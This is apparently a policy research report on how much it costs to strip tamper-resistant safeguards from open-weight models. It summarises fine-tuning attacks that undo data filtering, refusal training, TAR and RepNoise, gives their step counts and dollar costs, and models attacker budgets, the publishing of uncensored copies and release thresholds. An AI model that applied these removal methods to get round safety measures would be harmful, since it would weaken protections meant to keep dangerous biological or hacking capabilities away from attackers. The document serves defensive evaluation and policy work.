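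The results on new questions are less dramatic, but they are a better test of knowledge because a model can memorise the questions it trains on. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3%, and the filtered model after rescaling 54.0%. Rescaling closed about 60% of the gap, leaving six points. There were only 100 new questions, so six points is about six questions, and the true remaining gap could be larger or smaller.

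The comparison was also uneven because the researchers tried to speed up only the filtered model's learning. The unfiltered model might have learned faster after rescaling too, which would restore some of filtering's advantage. This doesn't matter to an attacker, since only the filtered model has a safeguard to undo, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the filter itself caused the original resistance. The experiment also used a very simple training algorithm, and rescaling may help less with the more adaptive ones that most people use.

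The tests differ so much in design that their step counts can't be compared directly.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | Measure of recovery | Longest attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test of the language model, 2025 | 24,453 documents, read twice | Questions that are hard to guess | 305 million tokens | Resisted throughout |
| Learning-rate comparison, February 2026 | Material behind WMDP-Bio | Over 60% on WMDP-Bio | 510 steps | Passed after 126 steps at the higher rate |
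| Rescaling experiment, October 2026 | 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions | Comparison with the unfiltered twin | 293 steps of four questions | Level on practised questions, six points behind on new ones |
| Protein models, October 2026 | 434,907 viral proteins | Matching the unfiltered twin | 1.31 billion tokens | Full recovery for under $80 |

The choice of data is probably the most important difference. Training on exam questions teaches a model to pass the exam, and an attacker who has a thousand good questions with answers already has some of the knowledge. Training on scientific documents is slower but closer to how someone would gain broad knowledge of a subject. The estimate of about $50 is therefore the better guide to the cost of restoring a whole subject, though the cheap attacks suggest it may be too high. A useful next experiment would repeat the 126-step attack on both twins and score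 them on the questions that are hard to guess.

### Attackers who don't have the missing data

An attacker can sometimes get around a filter without the material it removed. For a single question, giving the model a paper that contains the answer can be enough. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards held when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the papers' abstracts.

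In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which no virus filter would remove. This closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same data, so the filter still left a disadvantage. But an attacker who only wants to match the unfiltered model as it was before fine-tuning can close part of the gap with data the filter allows.

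Results were more encouraging for filters that remove only some viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues left out the viruses that infect humans, the models became worse mainly at those viruses, and training on the remaining ones did little to restore performance. A model needed data from a particular viral family to become good at it. Restricting access to the data could therefore make an attack much harder than the price of chips does, but most of the relevant viral sequences are already public.

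## How long a cost barrier lasts

A developer can't strengthen the safeguards on a model it has already released, and the computing needed to remove them gets cheaper every year. An attacker who can't afford to remove them today can keep the model files and wait. The protection from a cost barrier is therefore temporary, and a developer who wants it to last three years needs a barrier well above the attacker's budget on the day of release.

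The Effective Altruism Forum post on tamper resistance gives a formula for this margin. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, and removal must stay above a budget B for T years, then:

cost needed today = B × r^T

The post applies the formula to a budget of $10,000 and a goal of three years, at two rates. Hardware improvements alone give r = 1.4, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. Better algorithms supposedly cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, which raises r to 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. To meet the goal, removing the safeguard today has to cost about $27,000 ($10,000 × 1.4³) at the lower rate and about $741,000 ($10,000 × 4.2³) at the higher rate.

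Turned around, the formula gives the lifetime of a barrier that costs C today:

T = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

If removing a safeguard costs $100,000 today, someone with $10,000 could afford it after nearly seven years at the lower rate and after 19 months at the higher one. The attacks on filtered models described above cost $200 or less, so the same person could already afford them.

### How fast costs are falling

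More recent data roughly support the hardware rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 1.49 instead of 1.4, which raises the cost needed today from $27,000 to $33,000. Its 90% confidence range is 1.36 to 1.66, which corresponds to $25,000 to $46,000. The improvement was uneven, with almost none from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. These rates are based on purchase prices, but most attackers would rent, and rents can fall more slowly when chips are scarce.

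Estimates of software progress are far less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 9 for the most efficient models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. Despite the title, its expected figure is about 20. The table combines each estimate with hardware progress of 1.49 times a year.

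| Estimate | Software progress per year | Cost needed today to keep out $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | none | $33,000 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | $265,000 to $7.1 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 times (3 to 40) | $24 million ($0.9 million to $2.1 billion) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | $33 million ($265,000 to $4.1 billion) |
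| MIRI | 20 times (2 to 200) | $265 million ($265,000 to $265 billion) |

The ranges are this wide because researchers have to infer the rate from a few models, often without knowing how much computing went into them. One case suggests a slower rate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, describes a recent model, nanochat, that matches it for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including gains from hardware.

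The larger sums in the table make no sense as targets for a safeguard, because they exceed the cost of training any existing model. The formula is flawed because it applies one rate to two different costs.

### A falling ceiling and a falling tampering cost

These software estimates all measure how much less computing it takes to train a new model to an old level of ability. That gives the cost of retraining, which is only an upper limit on the cost of tampering. Someone who tampers with an old model starts from existing weights, so much of the progress doesn't help them.

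*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design to the Transformer, which language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Neither helps an attacker who already has a trained Transformer. The gains were also much smaller in small training runs, perhaps 20-fold over ten years at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the gain from better hardware. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, at about 10^19 FLOP, was closer in scale to these small runs than to the largest training runs, which now exceed 10^26. Fine-tuning a large model differs from training a small one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

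Some progress does carry over. The blog post on GPT-2 includes a guess that, apart from the Transformer and that rebalancing, improvements to the core learning algorithm have amounted to about 30% a year since 2018. An attacker could use some of those improvements, along with code that gets more out of each chip, although the gains from such code stop once a chip runs at full speed. Coding agents are also making the labour cheaper. The cost of data doesn't follow a trend, because a dataset that costs $50,000 to assemble becomes free once somebody posts it online.

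New attacks are the biggest worry because they arrive suddenly and can cause drops in cost that no annual rate describes. By the estimates given earlier, the known cost of attacking the *Deep Ignorance* model fell from about $18 to 12 cents when other researchers tried a higher learning rate, although they used an easier test of success.

So the two costs need separate formulas:

tampering cost after t years = cost today ÷ (hardware rate × attack rate)^t

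retraining cost after t years = cost today ÷ (hardware rate × software rate)^t

Nobody has measured the attack rate, which is the yearly improvement in methods for tampering with a fixed model. If it is 1 (no improvement), a safeguard must cost $33,000 to remove today for the removal cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. If it is 1.3, matching the 30% yearly improvement in learning algorithms, the safeguard must cost $73,000 to remove today. Both figures are at most a tenth of the forum post's $741,000, although a single clever attack could eliminate the difference.

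The ceiling also has to stay above $10,000. The next table shows what retraining would cost in three years, assuming $300 million for a leading system.

| Model | Retraining cost today | In three years, software progress 3× a year | In three years, software progress 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 10-billion-parameter model | $167,000 | $1,900 | $50 |
| Evo 2 | $10 million | $112,000 | $3,000 |
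| Leading system | $300 million | $3.4 million | $91,000 |

No safeguard could keep the hypothetical model's abilities out of reach of a $10,000 budget for three years, because training an equivalent model from scratch would become cheaper than removing the safeguard. For Evo 2, whether a safeguard could last that long depends on how fast training costs fall, and estimates of that rate from general language models may not apply to a DNA model. For a leading system, training an equivalent from scratch would still cost more than $10,000 after three years, so the weak point is the safeguard itself.

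The ceiling may fall more slowly for dangerous subjects than for general ability. As Epoch AI explains, much of the measured progress probably comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate. An attacker can use such text to cut costs only if a stronger model will write about the dangerous subject.

Because of the two rates, a safeguard's cost fraction can rise even as the safeguard gets cheaper to remove. Suppose removal costs $1,000 on the invented model, or 0.6% of the cost of retraining. With software progress of 10 times a year and no new attacks, the fraction reaches 100% in a little over two years, when tampering and retraining each cost about $410.

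### How the cost would have to grow with model size

The $200 estimate is for a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the models that worry people most are larger. The forum post therefore asks how steeply the cost of removal would have to rise with size. Using the power law from the previous section, in which cost grows as size to the power k:

k = ln(cost needed today ÷ $200) ÷ ln(parameters ÷ 7 billion)

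| Yearly fall in tampering cost | Cost needed today | k needed at 70 billion parameters | k needed at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.49 times | $33,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.94 times (1.49 × 1.3) | $73,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 4.2 times | $741,000 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

If the true starting cost is $50, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate, every k in the 70-billion column rises by 0.6 and every k in the 700-billion column by 0.3. Only active parameters count, so a 700-billion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time belongs in the 70-billion column.

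For the protein models, k was 1.2 to 1.5 over the whole range of sizes and 0.7 to 1.2 for the last step. Both are well below the 2.2 needed at 70 billion parameters. At 700 billion, filtering might be enough if the steeper trend over the whole range continues, but would fall short if the last step is the better predictor.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide a second measurement in *DETER*, this time on language models. Medicine again stood in for a dangerous subject, and they removed the most medical fifth of the training text. For some models they also added suppression: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

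| Parameters | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Each token takes more compute in a larger model, so these counts give a k of about 0.9 for filtering and 1.8 for filtering with suppression. The second figure is the most promising trend reported so far, but it is shaky because Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used weaker suppression on the largest. When they extended the attack on the two largest models, suppression lost its advantage over filtering out individual medical tokens, as measured on medical exam questions.

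The starting cost is also low, since undoing suppression in the largest model tested takes only about two cents of chip time at the prices used earlier. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, nearly 700 times the size of that model, removal would cost about $1,700. For removal to cost $33,000, k would have to be 2.2.

### What the time is for

The forum post leaves open how much time is enough. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that, because of the same falling costs, containing a given ability forever would mean watching more and more people. Toner would therefore use the buffer to prepare for the ability's spread. Preparation could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective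 equipment or helping power companies improve their computer security.

These defences take very different amounts of time. A software company can fix a known flaw in days or weeks, and once users have installed the fix, an old model's ability to exploit that flaw is of little use. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argues for restricting access to new models so that defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tools. A vaccine or a national stockpile can take years to prepare, and a model's information about a virus doesn't go out of date. A barrier that lasts three years might therefore give security teams far more time than they need to fix one batch of flaws, but not enough time to prepare biological defences.

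Suppose a defence takes two years to build and cuts the yearly damage from a type of fraud from $10 million to $1 million. A barrier that stops the fraud for those two years saves $20 million, and a third year saves only $1 million more. If nobody builds the defence, each further year still saves $10 million. But a barrier against a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic, may only delay it, so the barrier is worth little unless somebody uses the time to develop vaccines, screening or something else that will work when the barrier fails.

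The time can also run out early, if a rival releases an equally able model without safeguards. The useful life of a barrier is therefore the shorter of two periods:

useful time = min(time until removal is affordable, time until an unguarded equal appears)

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, so the second period could easily be under a year. Specialised biological models may take longer to replace because fewer groups build them, although Righetti and colleagues report that the computing used to train the leading ones is growing by a factor of two to four each year. Old models can also become more dangerous after release. Toner mentions that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

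A developer can delay attackers more reliably by releasing the weights later. Holding them back for six months gives defenders that long before anyone can tamper with them, barring a theft or leak, but honest users have to wait too. A safeguard that worked would let most of those users have the model immediately and withhold only its help with the guarded subject. At the removal costs measured so far, though, only a later release would delay an attacker with $10,000.

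## Cost thresholds for a release decision

Knowing how much it costs to remove a safeguard helps a developer only if some cost would change its decision to release the model. An increase from $50 to $100 would not change that decision, but an increase to $5 million might, depending on who wants the model without its safeguards and whether they would share it.

### When a price deters an attacker

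An attacker has a reason not to tamper with a model if:

tampering cost > min(budget, expected value, cheapest alternative)

The expected value of the unguarded model, meaning what an attacker stands to gain by having it, can be much smaller than the attacker's budget. Suppose a fraudster with $100,000 is planning a scam worth $50,000. If the unguarded model would raise the chance of success from 10% to 40%, it is worth 30% of $50,000, or $15,000. Paying $20,000 to remove the safeguards would then be a bad investment, even though the fraudster could easily afford it. This reasoning works less well for someone who wants to kill people, because the gain isn't in money and the budget is the only practical limit.

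Because attackers can switch to a cheaper substitute, as explained earlier, preventing the misuse takes a stronger condition:

min(tampering cost, cheapest alternative) > min(budget, expected value)

A developer controls only the first of these four quantities. Attackers also act on what they believe tampering will cost, so an overrated safeguard may deter them until someone publishes a cheap way to remove it.

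### How much attackers might spend

Researchers have measured attack costs far more carefully than attackers' budgets. The most specific suggestions come from the comments on *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a forum post that proposes making harmful training impossible, hard or expensive for an imagined attacker. A commenter asked which attacker the researchers had in mind, since Domenic Rosati's 2024 experiments had used only one pass through 10,000 samples. If each sample had 256 tokens and the model had 7 billion parameters, that attack would cost about 15 cents at the prices used earlier.

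The commenter thought that an open-source community trying to unlock a model might have at least $1 million. For China or a large terrorist group, the commenter suggested a budget of 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, and saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money. The table also includes an assumption about individuals, along with the attacker that OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss.

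| Attacker | Possible budget | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | Assumed here, a little above the $760 spent on the Evo 2 experiment |
| Organised online community | At least $1 million | Forum comment |
| Well-funded group | $1 million to $10 million in chip time | OpenAI's imagined attacker |
| State or large terrorist group | $3 million to $30 million for a model that cost $300 million | Forum comment, 1% to 10% of training cost |

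None of these figures was measured. The commenter didn't explain the $1 million, and the behaviour of online communities can't confirm it. Removing refusals currently costs a few dollars or less, so the fact that people do it now doesn't show whether they would do it for $500,000.

The suggested threshold for states is also too low for cheap models. The hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model costs $167,000 to train, and 1% to 10% of that is $1,670 to $16,700, less than any government can spend. The percentage makes sense only as a guess about how much a state would pay to avoid training an expensive model itself.

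In the same exchange, Rosati conceded that the attacks in the 2024 paper were "baby" sized, but described a future in which such defences might matter even against very rich attackers. If frontier models cost billions of dollars to train and governments can detect the training runs, a safeguard that is nearly as expensive to remove would force even rich attackers to do something governments could detect. This would work only if governments could also detect large tampering runs, and if the safeguard were thousands of times stronger than any that researchers have tested.

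### One person pays and everyone else copies

These budgets assume that each attacker pays separately, but one party can pay and then share the altered weights with everyone else.

Suppose that 10,000 people with $500 each want an unguarded model, along with 50 groups that have $50,000 and one enthusiast who has $1 million. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove seems to stop all but one of them. If the enthusiast pays and publishes, it stops nobody. The developer therefore has to set the threshold by the richest party willing to publish:

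tampering cost > the most that any willing publisher would spend

Some people who publish models with safeguards removed have no interest in crime. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards and calls the safeguards "censorship". Companies publish altered models too. OpenAI cites an uncensored version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in 2025. A company like that could spend far more than a hobbyist on removing safeguards and would have no reason to hide it.

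A developer can't know who will publish, so it is more realistic to work with probabilities. If n parties can afford to remove the safeguard, and each independently has a probability p of doing so and publishing the result, then:

chance of a public unguarded copy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each party able to remove the safeguards has an independent 2% chance of publishing the modified model, the chance of a public copy is 87% with a hundred such parties and 18% with ten. Raising the cost of removal can therefore reduce the risk without excluding every possible publisher, but it has to exclude most of them.

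The number of people willing to publish a model with a safeguard removed probably depends on the safeguard. Many people want a model that never refuses, for purposes such as fiction writing and security research. Far fewer would pay to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and then give the model away. A virology filter might therefore need a lower cost threshold than refusal training, though nobody has measured the difference.

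### What hosting rules and secrecy change

People already routinely copy models whose safeguards someone else has removed. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose the tags, and the count doesn't show how capable the models are or how many are near-duplicates. In June, Hugging Face listed about 437,000 downloads for a single altered model with 8 billion parameters. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users may be much smaller.

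Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards can do all of this without having been designed for it, so the company has room to decide case by case. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. According to Stokel-Walker, the company left up another version without safeguards by the same creator, which users could access after accepting conditions, and also left up other people's models marketed for attacks. The company did not explain why it had removed only one.

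Stricter rules would make copies harder to get. Someone might have to find an obscure site and risk downloading malware from a stranger. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering unguarded models to everyone. Such rules mainly hinder casual users, since a group willing to pay $10,000 can make its own copy.

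The richest attackers may be among the least likely to publish a tampered model. A government weapons programme that spends $10 million on tampering has good reasons to keep the result secret, since publishing it would arm the government's enemies and reveal its interests. The cost threshold for preventing a public copy can therefore be lower than a state's budget, though a threshold that low wouldn't prevent the state's own misuse.

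Criminals have a third option, to sell access. If a group spends $100,000 on removing a safeguard and finds 100 customers, it can recover its costs by charging each of them only $1,000. The group has an incentive to keep the weights private, but an employee can still leak them or a rival can steal them.

### OpenAI's alternative: test the worst case

A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by asking what would happen if the safeguards failed completely. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data on dangerous subjects and a seven-figure chip budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It then tried to make the model as dangerous as that attacker could.

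First, OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of ability on standard tests. The company then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using expert data and practice with a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

The biology version improved considerably. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with web access. The hacking version hardly improved. Every model scored 0% on attacks against simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints.

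OpenAI compared these results with its internal "High" capability level and with the abilities of existing open-weight models. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and gpt-oss exceeded the existing open-weight models only slightly. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

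A model that passes such a test needs no tamper resistance, so a cost threshold matters only when a model fails, meaning that it would add serious danger without its safeguards. The developer must then keep the weights closed, reduce the model's dangerous abilities, or show that few enough people could afford to restore them.

The test itself has a cost threshold, however, because the tester has to decide how hard to attack. A model that passes against an attacker with a few million dollars might still fail against one with $50 million or better data. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were small, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. It also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that it hadn't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning might have made those models more dangerous too, in which case gpt-oss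 added less to the existing risk than the comparison suggests.

A standard based only on existing models can also allow danger to build up gradually. If it allows each release to be 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger can double in fifteen releases. OpenAI warns about this and says developers should also consider absolute risk.

Newer models may be less likely to pass the test. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. OpenAI had already written in its study that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

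### The danger behind the safeguards grows with size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger ordinary safeguards conceal in models of different sizes. For each model, with and without its safeguards, they calculated:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is the difference between the two results. WMDP is the set of proxy questions described earlier. The requests came from a separate collection about biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

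In Meta's Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Guessing scores 25%, so the small model was 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the large one was 80% of the way. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests that the models answered from under 5% for most of them to up to 95%.

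A developer who tested only the intact models would have seen almost no increase in danger with size, because the models' refusals hid it. At a 95% answer rate, the measure would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, but for intact models it was below 0.05 at nearly every size. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it answered more of the dangerous requests even with its safeguards in place.

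The cost of removing safeguards did not keep up. Dombrowski and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning on 51 examples. At 1,000 tokens per example, one pass on the 405-billion-parameter model would take 0.12 exaFLOP, or about 17 cents of chip time. A model that large might need eight chips, which would cost $16 an hour to rent together, so even the practical minimum is low. Fine-tuning made the models worse at answering harmless questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the drop was smaller for larger models. A second method, which needed no training, caused almost no damage.

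These are older models with ordinary refusal training, and multiplying the two scores gives only a rough measure of danger. A model that never refuses and only guesses would still score 0.25. But Dombrowski and colleagues found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. If a larger model is worth more to an attacker, a removal cost that was high enough for its predecessor may no longer be enough.

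### A worked release decision

A developer could state its threshold as a fixed sum, such as $1 million, or as a fraction of the cost of retraining, such as 1%.

Suppose a company has a model that fails the worst-case test. It expects open release to bring $60 million in benefits that closed access would not. If a copy without safeguards became public, it expects $500 million of damage beyond what people could already do with other models. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is below 12% (60 ÷ 500).

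The company assumes that each party able to afford removing the safeguards has a 2% chance of doing so and publishing the result. It also guesses how many parties could afford removal at each price.

| Cost of removal | Cost fraction | Possible publishers who could pay | Chance of a public copy | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.001% | 5,000 | Nearly 100% | $500 million |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 500 | Nearly 100% | $500 million |
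| $200,000 | 1% | 100 | 87% | $434 million |
| $1 million | 5% | 30 | 45% | $227 million |
| $5 million | 25% | 5 | 10% | $48 million |

Raising the cost from $200 to $20,000 has practically no effect. The decision changes only when the cost is high enough that at most six possible publishers can pay it, which happens somewhere between $1 million and $5 million. The best safeguards researchers have tested would put this company in the first row.

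A rule that removing the safeguards must cost at least 1% of the retraining cost would allow release in the third row, where the expected damage is seven times the benefit. The rule fails because publishers' budgets don't depend on what the company spent on training. It would be even more lenient for a cheaper model. For the invented model that costs $167,000 to train, a removal cost of $1,670 would be enough. No safeguard on that model could meet a $1 million threshold, because anyone could train a replacement for less.

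A fixed sum that is enough for one model can be too low for the next. Suppose the company's next model costs $300 million, offers $120 million in benefits and could do $1.5 billion of damage. The chance of a public copy must now be below 8% for the benefits to exceed the expected damage. A removal cost of $5 million, which was enough for the first model, leaves about a 10% chance and $144 million of expected damage. Because $5 million is also 1.7% of the retraining cost, the release passes both the fixed-sum rule and the 1% rule, even though the company should reject it.

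The company therefore needs a new dollar threshold for each model, based on the damage it could do and the people who might publish it. The cost fraction is still useful for comparing defences on models of different sizes and showing how much they could improve. If the barrier has to last, the initial cost of removal must be even higher because prices fall. With hardware progress of 1.49 times a year, keeping that cost above $5 million for three years means starting at about $16.5 million, or 83% of what the first model cost to train.

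Every input here is a guess, and the number of possible publishers is the hardest to estimate. The calculation also leaves out attackers who keep an unguarded copy to themselves. If a single secret user could cause a catastrophe, the company would have to count everyone who could pay to remove the safeguards, including states. The required cost might then exceed that of retraining, in which case no safeguard could justify release.

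### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider", the party with legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold helps determine who has those duties and is not a standard of tamper resistance, though it could be mistaken for one.

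If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model that the law classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $4.6 million at the prices used earlier. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about $46,000.

A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large and small models differently.

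A threshold of one third of the original training compute would be far too high as a measure of security. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model used 0.055% of the original training compute, about 600 times less than the threshold. For the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model, the threshold is roughly $56,000, while teaching the model a missing subject costs $167. Almost everyone who removes a safeguard will stay well below the threshold, and a criminal who crossed it would be unlikely to notify the Commission.

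The guidelines leave some room for judgement. The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute figure is only an indication. Removing a dangerous model's refusals might cost a few cents and greatly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and mentions only the one-third test. The guidelines also say few modifications are expected to qualify at present, and call the criterion "primarily forward-looking". They are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

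In most cases, then, the original developer remains the only provider. An open licence exempts developers from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks whether or not they release the weights. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

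### What developers do now

Developers have mostly released weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight leading companies and found no such safeguards on any model whose weights they had released. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI had released the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released those of less capable ones. Anthropic had released none.

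OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The effect seems to have been small. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. This filtering was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is weak evidence of what a strict filter could achieve.

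Worst-case testing was also rare in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks for its Llama models, but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported a brief safety test of the intact Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported none. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Z.AI has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which judges a model by its maliciously fine-tuned versions.

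Some developers rely on licences that forbid harmful uses. *Beyond the Binary* notes that such terms are hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. It also found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It proposes a tiered system in which developers open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can control the risks, and more capable models face stricter conditions. A minimum dollar cost for removing safeguards could be one of those conditions, but a regulator would need a way to check the developer's figure.

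## Testing a cost claim by attack

A regulator who wants to check a developer's cost figure can hire people to attack the model. A success shows that removal costs no more than they spent, but a failure, as noted earlier, shows only that their methods didn't work within their budget. Testing can therefore only push the known figure down:

true cost ≤ cheapest successful attack so far

A release decision requires a lower bound on the cost of removal instead. The company in the worked example needed removal to cost about $5 million or more, and failed attacks can't prove that it does, however many there are. A mathematical proof could show this for the attacks it covers. Without one, the developer has to judge how hard the attackers tried and how many kinds of attack they left out.

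### How much a failed attack shows

The developers of TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, reported in 2024 that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They had tested it with 28 "adversaries", most of which used fine-tuning with different settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these attacks with the developers' code. In the original results, two of the three had achieved nothing and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%.

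Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in a training run. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Under the assumptions used earlier for TAR, five runs cost less than $6 in chip time. RepNoise failed in the same way. Its developers' code always presented the training data in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the best of five runs made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates the developers had tested.

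Chance can also reverse a comparison between defences. In the single-run results given earlier, RepNoise did better than BECON after 20 passes through the harmful data: 16% of answers were harmful with RepNoise and 27% with BECON. Nguyen and colleagues later repeated that attack with two more random seeds, which produced 44% and 37% with RepNoise and about 25% both times with BECON. An attacker can keep the most successful of the three runs, which gives 44% harmful answers with RepNoise and 27% with BECON.

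A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from failed runs is. Suppose each run of an attack costs $10 and succeeds with probability q, so that one success costs $10 ÷ q on average. After n failures in a row, the highest q that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

That gives 45% after five failures and 7% after forty. After five failures, the tester has spent $50 and can conclude only that a success costs at least $22 on average. After forty, the tester has spent $400 and the lower bound rises to about $140. In a long series, the lower bound is roughly a third of what the tester has spent. Supporting a lower bound of $5 million this way would take about $15 million of failed runs, and the result would apply only to one attack with one group of settings.

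Testers do better when they work out why an attack fails. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a TAR model often became unstable within the first few steps, which seemed to explain much of its resistance. They then chose settings that avoided the instability, and the attack worked reliably. A tester who only repeated the original attack could have missed the instability.

The same study found that an attacker didn't need dangerous text. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that the defence was not meant to suppress largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. A cost estimate that included $50,000 for a dangerous dataset would therefore have been far too high.

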